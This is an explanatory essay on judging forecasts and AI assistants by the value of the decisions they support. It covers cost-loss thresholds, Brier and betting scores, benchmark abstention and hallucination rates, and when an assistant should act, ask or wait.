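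The two sides disagree less than the title of the 2017 paper suggests. Assel and colleagues accept the Brier score as a general measure of prediction quality and use it in the early stages of building models, but they object to using it to choose a test for patients. Two of them, Assel and Vickers, have since made the same case against another popular measure, the F score, which combines the hit rate with the share of positive results that are correct (*The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, 2025). In their cancer example, the F score also favored a more specific test over the more sensitive one that patients needed.

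### Scores for a limited range of users

Flores and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They show that, for a user with threshold r,

net benefit = base rate − regret/(1 − r).

At any single threshold, the test with the lower regret therefore has the higher net benefit, so the two methods always rank tests the same way. They differ only in which thresholds they count. Decision curve analysis evaluates each threshold separately, while the Brier score averages over all of them, including many that no doctor would use.

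The proposed compromise is to average regret only over a plausible range, from a to b. This requires no integration. We raise every stated probability below a to a, lower every one above b to b, and calculate the Brier score as usual. We then do the same for a perfect forecast and subtract:

average regret from a to b = (clipped Brier score − clipped Brier score of a perfect forecast) / [2(b − a)].

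Flores and colleagues omit the 2 from this formula, and also when they equate the Brier score with average regret. With the costs they define, the 2 belongs in both places, and Ehm and colleagues include it for the Brier score. Omitting it doesn't change any ranking.

For users of the calendar assistants with ratios between 0.1 and 0.3, A has a clipped Brier score of 0.162, compared with 0.130 for a perfect forecast. Dividing the difference of 0.032 by 0.4 gives A an average regret of 0.080, compared with 0.120 for B. For ratios between 0.6 and 0.9, B is ahead by 0.047 to 0.059.

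Flores and colleagues tried their method on predictions of breast cancer risk. Doctors can offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk, but guidelines disagree on whether "high" starts at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Of the four models they compared, the one trained to emphasize the 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. But it had the best score when theithresholds were bounded between 1.66% and 3%, about 18% lower than the rest. An evaluator who used the ordinary score would have rejected the model best suited to this decision.

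One could instead average net benefit over the same range, but the result would mean something different because net benefit assigns every patient the same gain from a correct treatment. Flores and colleagues point out that patients with prostate cancer may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects are. Their gain from treatment, after subtracting the side effects, then differs, and the Brier score allows for this.

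A bounded score is no longer strictly proper. If the range is 0.1 to 0.3, an assistant gets the same score for stating 0.3 as for stating 0.9. This does no harm when choosing between finished models for users known to be in that range. But if developers trained an assistant on this score, they would have no reason to trust its probabilities outside the range.

### Two weather models and three decisions

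*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* shows how much the decision a forecast is used for can matter when general scores are nearly equal. It compares the ECMWF ensemble, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere, with ArchesWeatherGen, an AI model trained on past weather. Each produced 50 forecasts at a time for Europe in 2021. The general score was the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature.

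In the frost task, a simulated grower chooses whether to protect a crop. The two models had similar general scores fifteen days ahead, but using the AI model lowered the grower's costs by up to 15% for hardy crops, which are damaged only by severe cold, and raised them by up to 11% for crops damaged by mild cold. In the heat task, a health agency decides whether to protect vulnerable people. Using the AI model's forecasts ten days ahead lowered costs by up to 9% when only very high temperatures were dangerous.

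The third task showed only small differences. In it, a wind farm promises to deliver a certain amount of power and pays a penalty if it falls short. The paper suggests that how much to promise depends on the whole range of wind speeds, so no small part of the forecast matters much more than the rest. A general score should then be a better guide.

The results show that rankings can reverse, but a particular grower can't use them to decide which model to buy. The researchers invented the costs because they found no published cost functions for such decisions. The figures of 15%, 11% and 9% are the largest differences among many combinations of temperature and cost. The researchers also checked each model against a different weather record, which may account for part of the differences.

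### Betting returns

Prediction markets offer another way to measure a forecast's value. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a test in which language models used news reports and current market prices to forecast events traded on the exchange Kalshi. The paper evaluated 23 models and model settings on 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sports.

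Besides the Brier score, Yang and colleagues calculated what a bettor would have earned by following each model. The bettor spends $1 on every market, on "yes" if the model's probability is above the price and on "no" if it is below. A return of 1 means breaking even. The ranks below include the market prices as a 24th forecaster:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Rank | Return per $1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
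| GPT-5 (high effort) | 0.184 | 1 | 0.943 ± 0.042 | 6 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 3 | 0.899 ± 0.043 | 10 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 6 | 0.864 ± 0.052 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 10 | 0.982 ± 0.093 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 16 | 0.970 ± 0.104 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 24 | 0.884 ± 0.058 | 14 |

The rank correlation between the two rankings, calculated here from the full published list, is only 0.17, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. But much of the disagreement could be chance, because most of the returns are too close together to rank, given the 95% confidence intervals shown as margins in the table. When Yang and colleagues divided each model's average gain or loss by how much its returns varied, Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from first to 14th.

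Every forecaster lost money. A model that made no bets would have kept its dollar and ranked first, but the betting rule doesn't allow abstaining.

Betting returns measure whether a forecast helps someone who can already see the market price, which the Brier score leaves out. That person gains only if the forecast leads to a better decision than the price alone. According to *Foresight Arena*, even good agents can be expected to beat a busy market by only 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier score. In Prophet Arena, GPT-5's lead over the market was 0.003, well within the margin of error.

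The bets also fit the cost-loss model. A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event occurs. Someone who buys it for 50 cents loses 50 cents if the event doesn't occur and gains 50 cents if it does, so the cost-loss ratio is 0.5. In general, the ratio equals the price, so a betting return tests each forecast at a single threshold, whereas the Brier score covers all thresholds.

Yang and colleagues give an example in which the forecaster with the better expected Brier score loses money. An event has a true probability of 60%, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens is priced at 50 cents. One forecaster puts the probability at 45% and another at 90%. The first is closer to the truth and has an expected Brier score of 0.2625, against 0.33 for the second (lower is better). But because 45% is below the price, the first forecaster bets on "no" and loses an average of 10 cents per contract, while the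 second bets on "yes" and gains an average of 10 cents. For a user who should act only if the probability is above 70%, the second forecaster's error would be more harmful, because it would lead them to act when the true probability is too low.

For the same reason, a better forecaster can earn less. *A Probabilistic Model for Predicting Shot Success in Football* (2021) found that better match forecasts did not clearly lead to higher profits. If most of the improvement is in forecasts far from the price, those bets stay the same, while a few forecasts close to the price may get slightly worse and end up on the wrong side of it.

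Returns also depend heavily on long shots, because $1 buys more contracts when the price is low. The University of Chicago describes a soccer match in which o3-mini gave Toronto a 30% chance while the market gave it 11%. Toronto won, and the bet returned nine times the stake, enough to pay for eight losing bets. One such result is weak evidence about whether 30% was a good estimate.

A bettor can even make money without forecasting well. Wunderlich and Memmert (2020), in *Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?*, showed this with theory, a simulation and data from three sports. *Not feeling the buzz* (2023) gives one explanation. The average of many bookmakers' odds is a good forecast, so a bettor can profit by finding a bookmaker whose odds are much more generous than that average. When betting is simulated with historical odds, the generous offer may be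 an error in the data.

Finally, returns depend on how the bettor divides the money. In Prophet Arena, a model that puts the probability at 51% when the price is 50 cents bets the whole dollar on "yes," as it would at 99%. Yang and colleagues derive the best strategy for a cautious bettor who maximizes the average logarithm of the payoff. If this bettor puts the probability of "yes" at 45%, they bet 45 cents on "yes" and 55 cents on "no," whatever the price.

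In the example above, the cautious bettor's money would shrink by about 2.5% per bet on average when following the 45% forecast and by about 25% when following the 90% forecast, so the more accurate forecaster is now ahead. In general, a cautious bettor's returns would rank the models exactly as the logarithmic score does. This is because the logarithm of the payoff is the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome minus the logarithm of that outcome's price, and the price is the same for every model.

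## Where the costs come from, and the costs a benchmark assumes

The costs in the calendar example are invented, but researchers have estimated real ones for a few decisions that depend on the weather. Richardson lists these cost-loss ratios from earlier studies:

| Decision | Cost-loss ratio |
|---|---|
| Protecting raisins while they dry | 0.03 |
| Protecting orchards | 0.02–0.05 |
| Loading extra fuel on aircraft | 0.01–0.12 |
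| Gritting roads in winter | 0.125 |

All these ratios are in the lowest eighth of the range from 0 to 1, so the Brier score gives users with such ratios little weight. Richardson's example is the ECMWF ensemble's five-day forecasts of more than 20 mm of precipitation in a day, an event that happened on about 2% of occasions. The ensemble's Brier skill was only 0.06, but some users with low ratios got about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts.

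Such estimates are uncommon even in meteorology. *The economic value of weather forecasts*, a review of 175 journal articles and 15 policy reports, found that most studies use theoretical models. Estimated benefits vary by several orders of magnitude, even within one part of an industry. In *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023) knew of no published study of a real decision in which users took their own cost-loss ratio as the probability threshold for acting.

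### Estimating the costs of an assistant's mistakes

For a calendar assistant, time is the simplest cost to measure. A researcher could time how long users take to notice and delete an unwanted entry, and how long they spend apologizing for and rearranging a missed meeting. Other mistakes cost money. If an assistant wrongly buys a nonrefundable $200 ticket, the user loses $200. If it wrongly waits and the fare rises by $50, the user loses $50. The ratio of the first loss to the sum of both is 200/250, or 0.8.

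Users can also state the trade-off themselves, by saying how many unwanted entries they would delete to avoid one missed meeting. Someone who answers three has a ratio of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. This question is easier to answer than Richardson's choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, though people may answer either carelessly.

Logs record what users do rather than what they say. Suppose recalibrated A lets its user switch automatic entries on or off at each probability level. A user who leaves them on at 60% but switches them off at 40% probably has a ratio between those two figures. Logs of deleted entries are less informative, because they show how often A created unwanted entries but not what the missed meetings cost.

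Only the harm that an action would prevent should count. Richardson's general formula divides the cost of acting by the part of the loss that acting avoids. Suppose a missed meeting wastes 15 minutes, but the user rarely looks at the calendar and would miss a third of the meetings even when they are on it. A missing entry then loses the user 10 minutes on average instead of 15. If an unwanted entry wastes 5 minutes, the ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

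A rough estimate of the ratio is often good enough. Recalibrated A makes the same decisions for every ratio between 0.2 and 0.4, because it gives no message a probability in between. If an unwanted entry costs 5 minutes, we only need to know that a missed meeting costs between 7.5 and 20. Even a larger error may do limited harm. If A used a ratio of 0.5 for a user whose ratio is 0.25, its relative value would fall from 0.56 to 0.48. If it used 0.85, it would create no entries and its relative value would be zero.

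The weather studies Richardson cites apply the model to financial decisions, and he reports no survey of users' preferences. In the two AI examples below, the researchers chose the payoffs instead of measuring what mistakes cost users.

### The threshold implied by a payoff

Any test that awards points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions implies a threshold. Suppose a right answer earns α points, a wrong one loses β, and "I don't know" earns γ. A model that is right with probability p should expect pα − (1 − p)β points from answering. This is more than γ when

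p > (β + γ)/(α + β).

This is the cost-loss rule again. Answering wrongly instead of abstaining costs β + γ, and abstaining when the answer would have been right costs α − γ. The two costs add up to α + β.

| Scoring | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| I-CALM | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| I-CALM with a larger penalty | 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 0.994 |

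Accuracy is the right score only for someone who is no worse off with a wrong answer than with no answer. Under accuracy scoring, a model should guess even when it has almost no chance of being right.

Some tests are much stricter. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page also describes a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, in which a document gets no credit if it contains one material hallucination, meaning an important invented claim. Suppose a draft is sure of 90% of the credit, and one more claim would raise this to 100% if right but forfeit everything if wrong. The model should include the claim only if its probability is above 90%. (This assumes that credit otherwise rises with the number of criteria the draft meets.)

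### Telling a model the payoffs

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model abstains more sensibly when the prompt states the payoffs. The payoffs are +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know." The prompt also asks for the model's confidence and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention the model still has to give its best guess, which shows whether it withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

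They tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure ones. Announcing the payoffs reduced the share of questions it answered from 76% to 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong from 43% to 36%. The table compares these results with two simpler prompts, and its last column applies the announced payoffs to every row:

| Prompt | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Points per question |
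|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | −0.05 |
| I-CALM without the payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.20 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.34 |
| Say "I don't know" if you truly don't know | 29% | 22% | 0.45 |
| (Never answering) | 0% | – | 0.40 |

Announcing the payoffs improved the model's score, but it would have scored higher, at 0.4, by never answering. Only 64% of its answers were right, and under these payoffs answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 70%. I-CALM also scored below 0.4 with the two other models in the main comparison, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B.

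Zong and colleagues nevertheless consider the plain "I don't know" prompt too cautious. They judge abstention by the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, which is Peirce's score. I-CALM scores 0.44 and the plain prompt 0.35. This score equals the relative value for a user whose threshold is the base rate. Here the base rate is the share of questions GPT-5 mini would get right if it had to answer them all, which is a little under half. A user with a threshold near 50% should therefore prefer I-CALM, while a user whose costs match the announced payoffs should prefer the plain prompt.

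The payoffs in a prompt can make this model more cautious, but they can't be relied on to set a particular threshold for answering. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, the model withheld 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 48% before. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40 had a much larger effect, but the model still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right, even though no answer could earn more than 1 point.

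### Why a guessing rate doesn't rank models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built its own knowledge test around a penalty for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The overall score is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If no answers are partly correct, the threshold is 0.5, as in the table above. The instructions imply a higher threshold, since they tell models to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A model that followed them by answering only when at least 80% confident would lose points on average.

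A threshold of 0.5 suits someone for whom a wrong answer would do as much harm as a right one would do good. Zong and colleagues describe a person injured in an accident who asks how long they have to file a complaint. If a wrong date would do nine times as much harm as a right one would do good, the threshold should be 0.9. Artificial Analysis (2025) limits its argument for penalties to factual knowledge, because in programming an attempt that may fail can still be useful.

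The company also publishes a "hallucination rate," the number of wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not answer correctly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate also depends on how much reasoning a model does. Carbon's rate is 11% at its high reasoning setting and 4% at medium.

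This guessing rate has the same weakness as the meteorologists' false alarm rate, since a model that never answers gets a rate of zero. In September 2026, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 1%, while GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score with a rate of around 50%.

The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score on the current version of the test, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. It must therefore answer about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. It often guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but this happens on relatively few questions.

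A lower guessing rate need not make a model's answers more reliable either. The following figures are for three models from spring 2026. The overall scores come from Artificial Analysis and the guessing rates from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. Together they determine the shares of right and wrong answers:

| Model | Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Right when not abstaining | Overall score |
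|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 57% | 37% | 61% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 55% | 22% | 71% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 46% | 20% | 70% | 26 |

The fifth column leaves out partly correct answers. Claude guessed less than Gemini, but its answers were no more reliable and it gave fewer right ones, so hardly any user would benefit from its lower rate of guessing. GPT-5.5 gave the most right answers but also by far the most wrong ones, so it was the best choice only for users with thresholds below roughly 0.1, who are harmed very little by wrong answers.

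The choice can also depend on the user. Suppose a cautious model answers 50% of questions correctly and, with a guessing rate of 4%, gets 2% wrong. Fable gives 29 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Fable is better unless a wrong answer does more than 2.9 times as much harm as a right one does good, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.74. If the cautious model answered only 20% correctly, with the same guessing rate, Fable would be better up to a threshold of 0.87.

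A lower guessing rate helps everyone if the model still gives as many right answers, because it then gives fewer wrong ones. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

### Users who dislike risk

These thresholds assume that users care only about their average loss. Relative utility value, a measure from Laugesen and colleagues, drops this assumption. It replaces each amount of money with its utility, a number for how good the outcome is to the user. A forecast's value is its gain in utility over a baseline, divided by the gain from perfect forecasts. The measure also covers decisions with more than two options, such as how much water to release from a dam. For a yes-or-no decision with fixed costs and a user who is indifferent to risk, it gives the same result as ordinary relative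 value.

Suppose someone with $10,000 can spend $1,000 to prevent a loss of $5,000. The cost-loss ratio is 0.2. A common way to represent dislike of risk is to let utility be the logarithm of the money a person has left, so that each further dollar lost hurts more. This person should protect at any probability above

ln(10,000/9,000) / ln(10,000/5,000) = 0.15.

If the amounts were $10 and $50, the threshold would be 0.20, as in the simple model, because risk aversion makes little difference when the stakes are small compared with the user's wealth.

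With an assistant, acting is often the risky choice, and in those cases disliking risk raises the threshold for acting. Suppose the same person's assistant is about to pay a $5,000 bill. Paying it wrongly would lose $5,000, while wrongly holding it back would incur a $1,250 late fee. The probability that paying is right must reach 0.80 for someone indifferent to risk and 0.84 for someone with logarithmic utility.

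Laugesen and colleagues tested their measure on forecasts of river flow up to 30 days ahead in Australia's Murray–Darling Basin. The forecasts were typically more valuable to users who disliked risk, though the effect varied with the decision and the size of the possible damage. For users with expensive precautions, treating a choice among several levels of action as a yes-or-no choice gave misleading values for forecasts more than a week ahead. The case study compared the forecasts only with a baseline, so it shows how assumptions change a forecast's value but doesn't show which of two competing systems is better.

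Dislike of risk can also reduce the value of a forecast. *From skill to value* examined seasonal forecasts for managing Lake Como in Italy, which supplies water to farmers. The forecasts brought almost no benefit in average conditions but were worth about 15% of the farmers' profit in intense droughts, a benefit that users' risk aversion could undermine, according to the study.

### Losses that build up

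The simple model also assumes that each loss is the same size, whatever happened before. In a World Bank paper, *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption fails for extreme weather. A second flood may do more damage than the first because emergency services are already overstretched. Their framework adds a penalty for missing several events in a row, and another for repeated false alarms, which make people trust forecasts less.

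A similar penalty can change which calendar assistant is better. The user with a ratio of 0.65 loses 13 minutes to an unwanted entry and 7 to a missed meeting. Suppose a missed meeting costs 14 minutes if the assistant also missed the previous meeting the user wanted, perhaps because colleagues are less forgiving the second time. We assume that the misses are scattered at random:

| Assistant | Creates entries from | Unwanted entries | Missed meetings | Minutes lost, fixed costs | Minutes lost, repeated misses count double |
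|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recalibrated | 0.8 | 20 | 170 | 1,450 | 2,260 |
| A recalibrated | 0.6 | 60 | 110 | 1,550 | 1,890 |
| B | 0.95 | 4 | 174 | 1,270 | 2,120 |

With fixed costs, B is the best choice, but when repeated misses count double, A is better if it acts at probabilities of 0.6 or higher. B misses 70% of the wanted meetings, so most of its misses directly follow another miss. If its misses were concentrated in one busy week, they would do even more damage, but its Brier score would be the same.

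Olivetti and colleagues compared two ECMWF systems for cities exposed to weather hazards: a high-resolution physics-based model and an AI model trained on past weather. In some southern European cities, the physics-based model caught more of the events and was the better choice when protection was cheap, while the AI model gave fewer false alarms and was better when protection was expensive. The cost-loss ratio produces this reversal even without penalties for repeated mistakes. Olivetti and colleagues also found that assumptions about penalties and compounding losses strongly affect the forecasts' value and often substantially change the conclusions one would draw from meteorological skill alone.

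### Actions that can't be undone

Suppose an assistant tidying a folder can delete a file it believes is a duplicate. Deleting the only copy of someone's work would lose them 10,000 minutes, about four working weeks, while keeping a useless file wastes 10 minutes. Deleting is the better choice only if the probability that the file is a duplicate is above 10,000/10,010, or 0.999.

At that probability, the average user neither gains nor loses from a deletion. But if 1,000 users each have one file deleted, about 999 of them save 10 minutes and one loses four weeks of work. The company that runs the assistant can average over all of them, while that one user bears the whole loss. A user who had 1,000 such files deleted over the years would have a 63% chance of losing four weeks of work at least once.

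Checking whether the assistant is reliable enough is also very hard. To be 95% confident that fewer than one deletion in 1,000 is wrong, an evaluator would need about 3,000 deletions without a single mistake. None of the groups in the calendar example comes close to that. B's most reliable group has 80 messages, with four mistakes.

If an irreversible loss is treated as infinite, the threshold becomes 1 and the assistant can never delete anything. An alternative is to limit each user's risk directly, for example to a 1% chance of a serious loss per year. An assistant that deletes 50 files a year for each user would then have to be right in about 99.98% of cases, and confirming this would take about 15,000 deletions without a mistake.

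It may be easier to make the action reversible. Suppose deleted files stay in a trash folder for a month, users notice 90% of wrong deletions in time, and restoring a file takes 10 minutes. A wrong deletion then loses the user about 1,000 minutes on average instead of 10,000, and the threshold falls to 0.99. An evaluator could confirm that level of reliability with about 300 deletions in a row without a mistake.

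## Acting on inferred intent: act, ask or do nothing

An assistant that is unsure what the user wants can ask. The basic cost-loss model leaves this option out, and adding it changes which calendar assistant some users should choose.

### LookOut

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an early calendar assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to schedule an appointment or see the calendar. If the probability was high enough, it searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment. If it could find only a vague date, it displayed the relevant week and left the rest to the user.

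Horvitz gave each of four outcomes a utility from 0 to 1:

| | User wants help | User doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | u(act, wanted) | u(act, unwanted) |
| LookOut does nothing | u(nothing, wanted) | u(nothing, unwanted) |

Let w = u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted), which is what the user loses through a wrong action. Let m = u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted), which is what the user loses through a missed one. If the user wants help with probability p, acting and doing nothing have the same expected utility when pm = (1 − p)w, so LookOut should act when

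p > w/(w + m).

This is the cost-loss rule again, with utilities in place of money or minutes.

The threshold can change during the day. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. A large screen lowers it, because the window covers less of the user's work. Being in a hurry also lowers it, because the user loses more by having to open the calendar by hand. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the thresholds directly.

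The rule needs calibrated probabilities, and LookOut's first training set made these unlikely. About 500 of its messages called for the calendar and 500 did not, a base rate of 50%. Few people want to schedule something after half of their emails, so LookOut's probabilities would be too high, as A's were for the user who wanted fewer meetings. If the real base rate is 25% and nothing else corrects the probabilities, a stated 90% corresponds to an actual probability of 75%, and a stated 50% to 25%. At a base rate of 10%, a stated 90% corresponds to only 50%.

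LookOut kept collecting examples by recording whether the user opened the calendar after reading a message. Retraining on these would bring the base rate closer to the user's own. Until then, adjusting the odds in the same way as for A would be enough.

### When a question is worth asking

LookOut could also ask whether the user wanted an appointment. This adds two utilities, one for asking a user who wants help and one for asking a user who doesn't. Asking usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but it is less convenient for the user than LookOut doing the right thing without asking. The probability that the user wants help now has two thresholds. LookOut does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

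If every question causes the user the same loss, q, and the answer is always right, asking has an expected loss of q. Doing nothing has an expected loss of pm, so asking is better than doing nothing when p is above q/m. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)w, so asking is better than acting when p is below 1 − q/w.

The cautious user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.85 has an assistant that sends invitations to clients. This user loses 17 minutes to a wrong invitation and 3 to a missed one. If a question takes 1 minute, the assistant should ask when the probability that the user wants the invitation sent is between 1/3 (0.33) and 1 − 1/17 (0.94).

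The table shows what happens on the 1,000 messages:

| Assistant | Stated probability | Messages | Best choice | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 and 0.3 | 700 | Do nothing | 70 missed × 3 = 210 |
| A | 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | 300 | Ask | 300 × 1 = 300 |
| B | 0.1 and 0.2 | 920 | Do nothing | 174 missed × 3 = 522 |
| B | 0.95 | 80 | Act | 4 wrong × 17 = 68 |

The user now loses 510 minutes with A and 590 with B, compared with 750 if no invitation is ever sent. The option to ask raises A's relative value from −0.13 to 0.32 and leaves B's at 0.21, so A now ranks above B.

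A gains because it identifies 300 messages that contain 180 of the 250 wanted meetings. That is reliable enough to justify asking about them, but not to justify sending invitations without asking. B gains nothing because its probabilities are either too low to justify a question or just high enough to make one unnecessary.

Asking also makes A's overconfidence harmless for this user. Recalibration lowers 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but these are all still between the two thresholds. A now asks about all 100 messages at 0.9, 20 of which previously led to wrong invitations.

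This depends on the question taking little of the user's time. If it took 2 minutes, the assistant should ask only at probabilities between 0.67 and 0.88. A would again send invitations at 0.9, and its relative value would be −0.16. If the question took more than 2.55 minutes, the two thresholds would cross, and the assistant should never ask this user.

The next table gives the relative value for all three users from the earlier comparison, first without questions and then with questions that cost 1 minute:

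| Cost-loss ratio | A at face value | A recalibrated | B | Asking about every message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.51 → 0.73 | 0.56 → 0.75 | 0.30 → 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.65 | 0.11 → 0.59 | 0.17 → 0.59 | 0.27 → 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 0.85 | −0.13 → 0.32 | 0 → 0.32 | 0.21 → 0.21 | −0.33 |

At a ratio of 0.25, where a missed meeting counts as a loss of 15 minutes, the assistants are almost equally good because they ask about nearly everything. A, taken at face value, asks 900 questions, and B asks 920. An assistant that always asked without reading the messages would do about as well. Few people would put up with 900 questions, though, and the loss from each one would probably grow as they became more annoying.

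Timing also affects how disruptive an offer of help is. Horvitz measured how long users spent on an email before opening the calendar themselves, and found that they took longer over longer messages, up to a limit. LookOut therefore waited before offering help. If the user didn't reply to a question, it waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want the service, then apologized and disappeared.

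### Waiting for the next forecast

*Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extends the cost-loss model to a related choice, in which the user can put off a decision until a better weather forecast arrives. In the paper's example, an organizer has planned an event for Saturday. Canceling on Thursday costs C₂. Waiting for Friday's better forecast raises the cost of canceling to C₁, and holding the event in bad weather costs L, which is higher still.

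They solve the problem backward. On Friday the organizer faces the ordinary cost-loss decision and should cancel if the probability of bad weather is above C₁/L. On Thursday, the organizer needs two numbers to judge whether to wait:

- c, the probability that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to make them cancel
- d, the probability of bad weather on Saturday if Friday's forecast does not make them cancel.

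Waiting then has an expected cost of cC₁ + (1 − c)dL, and the organizer should cancel on Thursday if C₂ is lower than that. (The inequality as first printed in the paper is missing a minus sign.)

Suppose canceling costs $3,000 on Thursday and $5,000 on Friday, bad weather costs $10,000, and Thursday's forecast gives a 40% chance of it. The organizer should cancel under the basic rule, since 40% is above 3,000/10,000, or 30%. But suppose Friday's forecast is likely to be much clearer, with a 40% chance of being 85% and a 60% chance of being 10%. Waiting then costs 0.4 × $5,000 + 0.6 × 0.1 × $10,000 = $2,600 on average, which is less than $3,000, so the organizer should wait.

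If Friday's forecast will instead be either 35% or 45%, it can't change the decision, because both are below the 50% needed to cancel on Friday. Waiting would cost $4,000 on average, so the organizer should cancel on Thursday. Thursday's forecast is a 40% chance of bad weather in both cases, but the right decision also depends on how much the forecast is likely to change. Messori, Jewson and Scher (2021) call this "probabilities of probabilities" in *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?*

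Jewson and colleagues compared their rule with three simpler ones: always deciding on Thursday, always waiting until Friday, and applying the basic cost-loss rule on both days. On 10,000 simulated cases, no simpler rule ever beat theirs. They then tested the rules on real temperature forecasts for 2,760 summer days in Stockholm, counting the hottest 30% of days as "bad weather". Their rule was the best overall, although a simpler rule did better for some combinations of costs.

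An assistant can also wait. If the user is likely to reply to the sender within an hour, the reply may show whether they want the meeting, but someone else may take the time slot first. Asking the user is like getting Friday's forecast early, except that the user has to provide the information. In both cases, new information is worth getting only if it could change the decision.

### REVOIR

The value of information is how much the expected outcome improves from learning something before acting. When a message has a 60% chance of containing a wanted meeting, the user with a ratio of 0.85 loses an average of 1.8 minutes if the assistant does nothing and 6.8 if it sends an invitation. A correct answer would reduce the loss to zero, so it is worth 1.8 minutes, and a question that takes 1 minute is worth asking.

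Requests to an assistant usually have many possible meanings, and an evaluator can't list them all in advance. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, introduced a method called REVOIR that uses a language model to estimate the value of a question in such cases. In their experiment on ambiguous questions, it works as follows:

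1. The model proposes five things the user might mean. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the scores are scaled to add up to 1.
2. The model drafts an answer and estimates how good it would be under each of the five meanings. The average, weighted by the scores and reduced by the cost of reading the answer, is the value of acting now.
3. The model drafts five clarifying questions. For each question and each meaning, it simulates the user's reply, updates the scores, drafts a new answer and estimates how good that would be. The average, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the reply, is the value of asking.
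4. REVOIR asks the best question if its value is higher than the value of acting now. Otherwise it gives the answer.

Step 2 changes if the user can correct a wrong answer. A correction also gives the assistant information, so the value of acting includes the chance of a correction and a better second attempt. Earlier methods for deciding when to ask generally assumed the conversation ended once the assistant acted.

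The possibility of correction can make questions pointless. Suppose the assistant with the cautious user holds each invitation for an hour, and canceling an unwanted one takes the user 2 minutes. A wrong action now costs 2 minutes instead of 17, and the range in which the assistant should ask shrinks from 0.33–0.94 to 0.33–0.50. If canceling takes only 1 minute, the same as answering a question, the assistant should never ask. It should act whenever the probability is above 0.25. (This assumes that the user always notices in time.)

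REVOIR looks only one question ahead. If an assistant needs both a date and a place before it can do anything useful, asking for either one alone has no value, so REVOIR may ask for neither.

### How well REVOIR works

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on two tasks, with a language model playing the user in both. In the first, ADAPT, an agent prepares meals in a text-only simulation for a person whose preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it doesn't know. The score is the share of these preferences that the agent satisfies. REVOIR satisfied 56–59%, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions.

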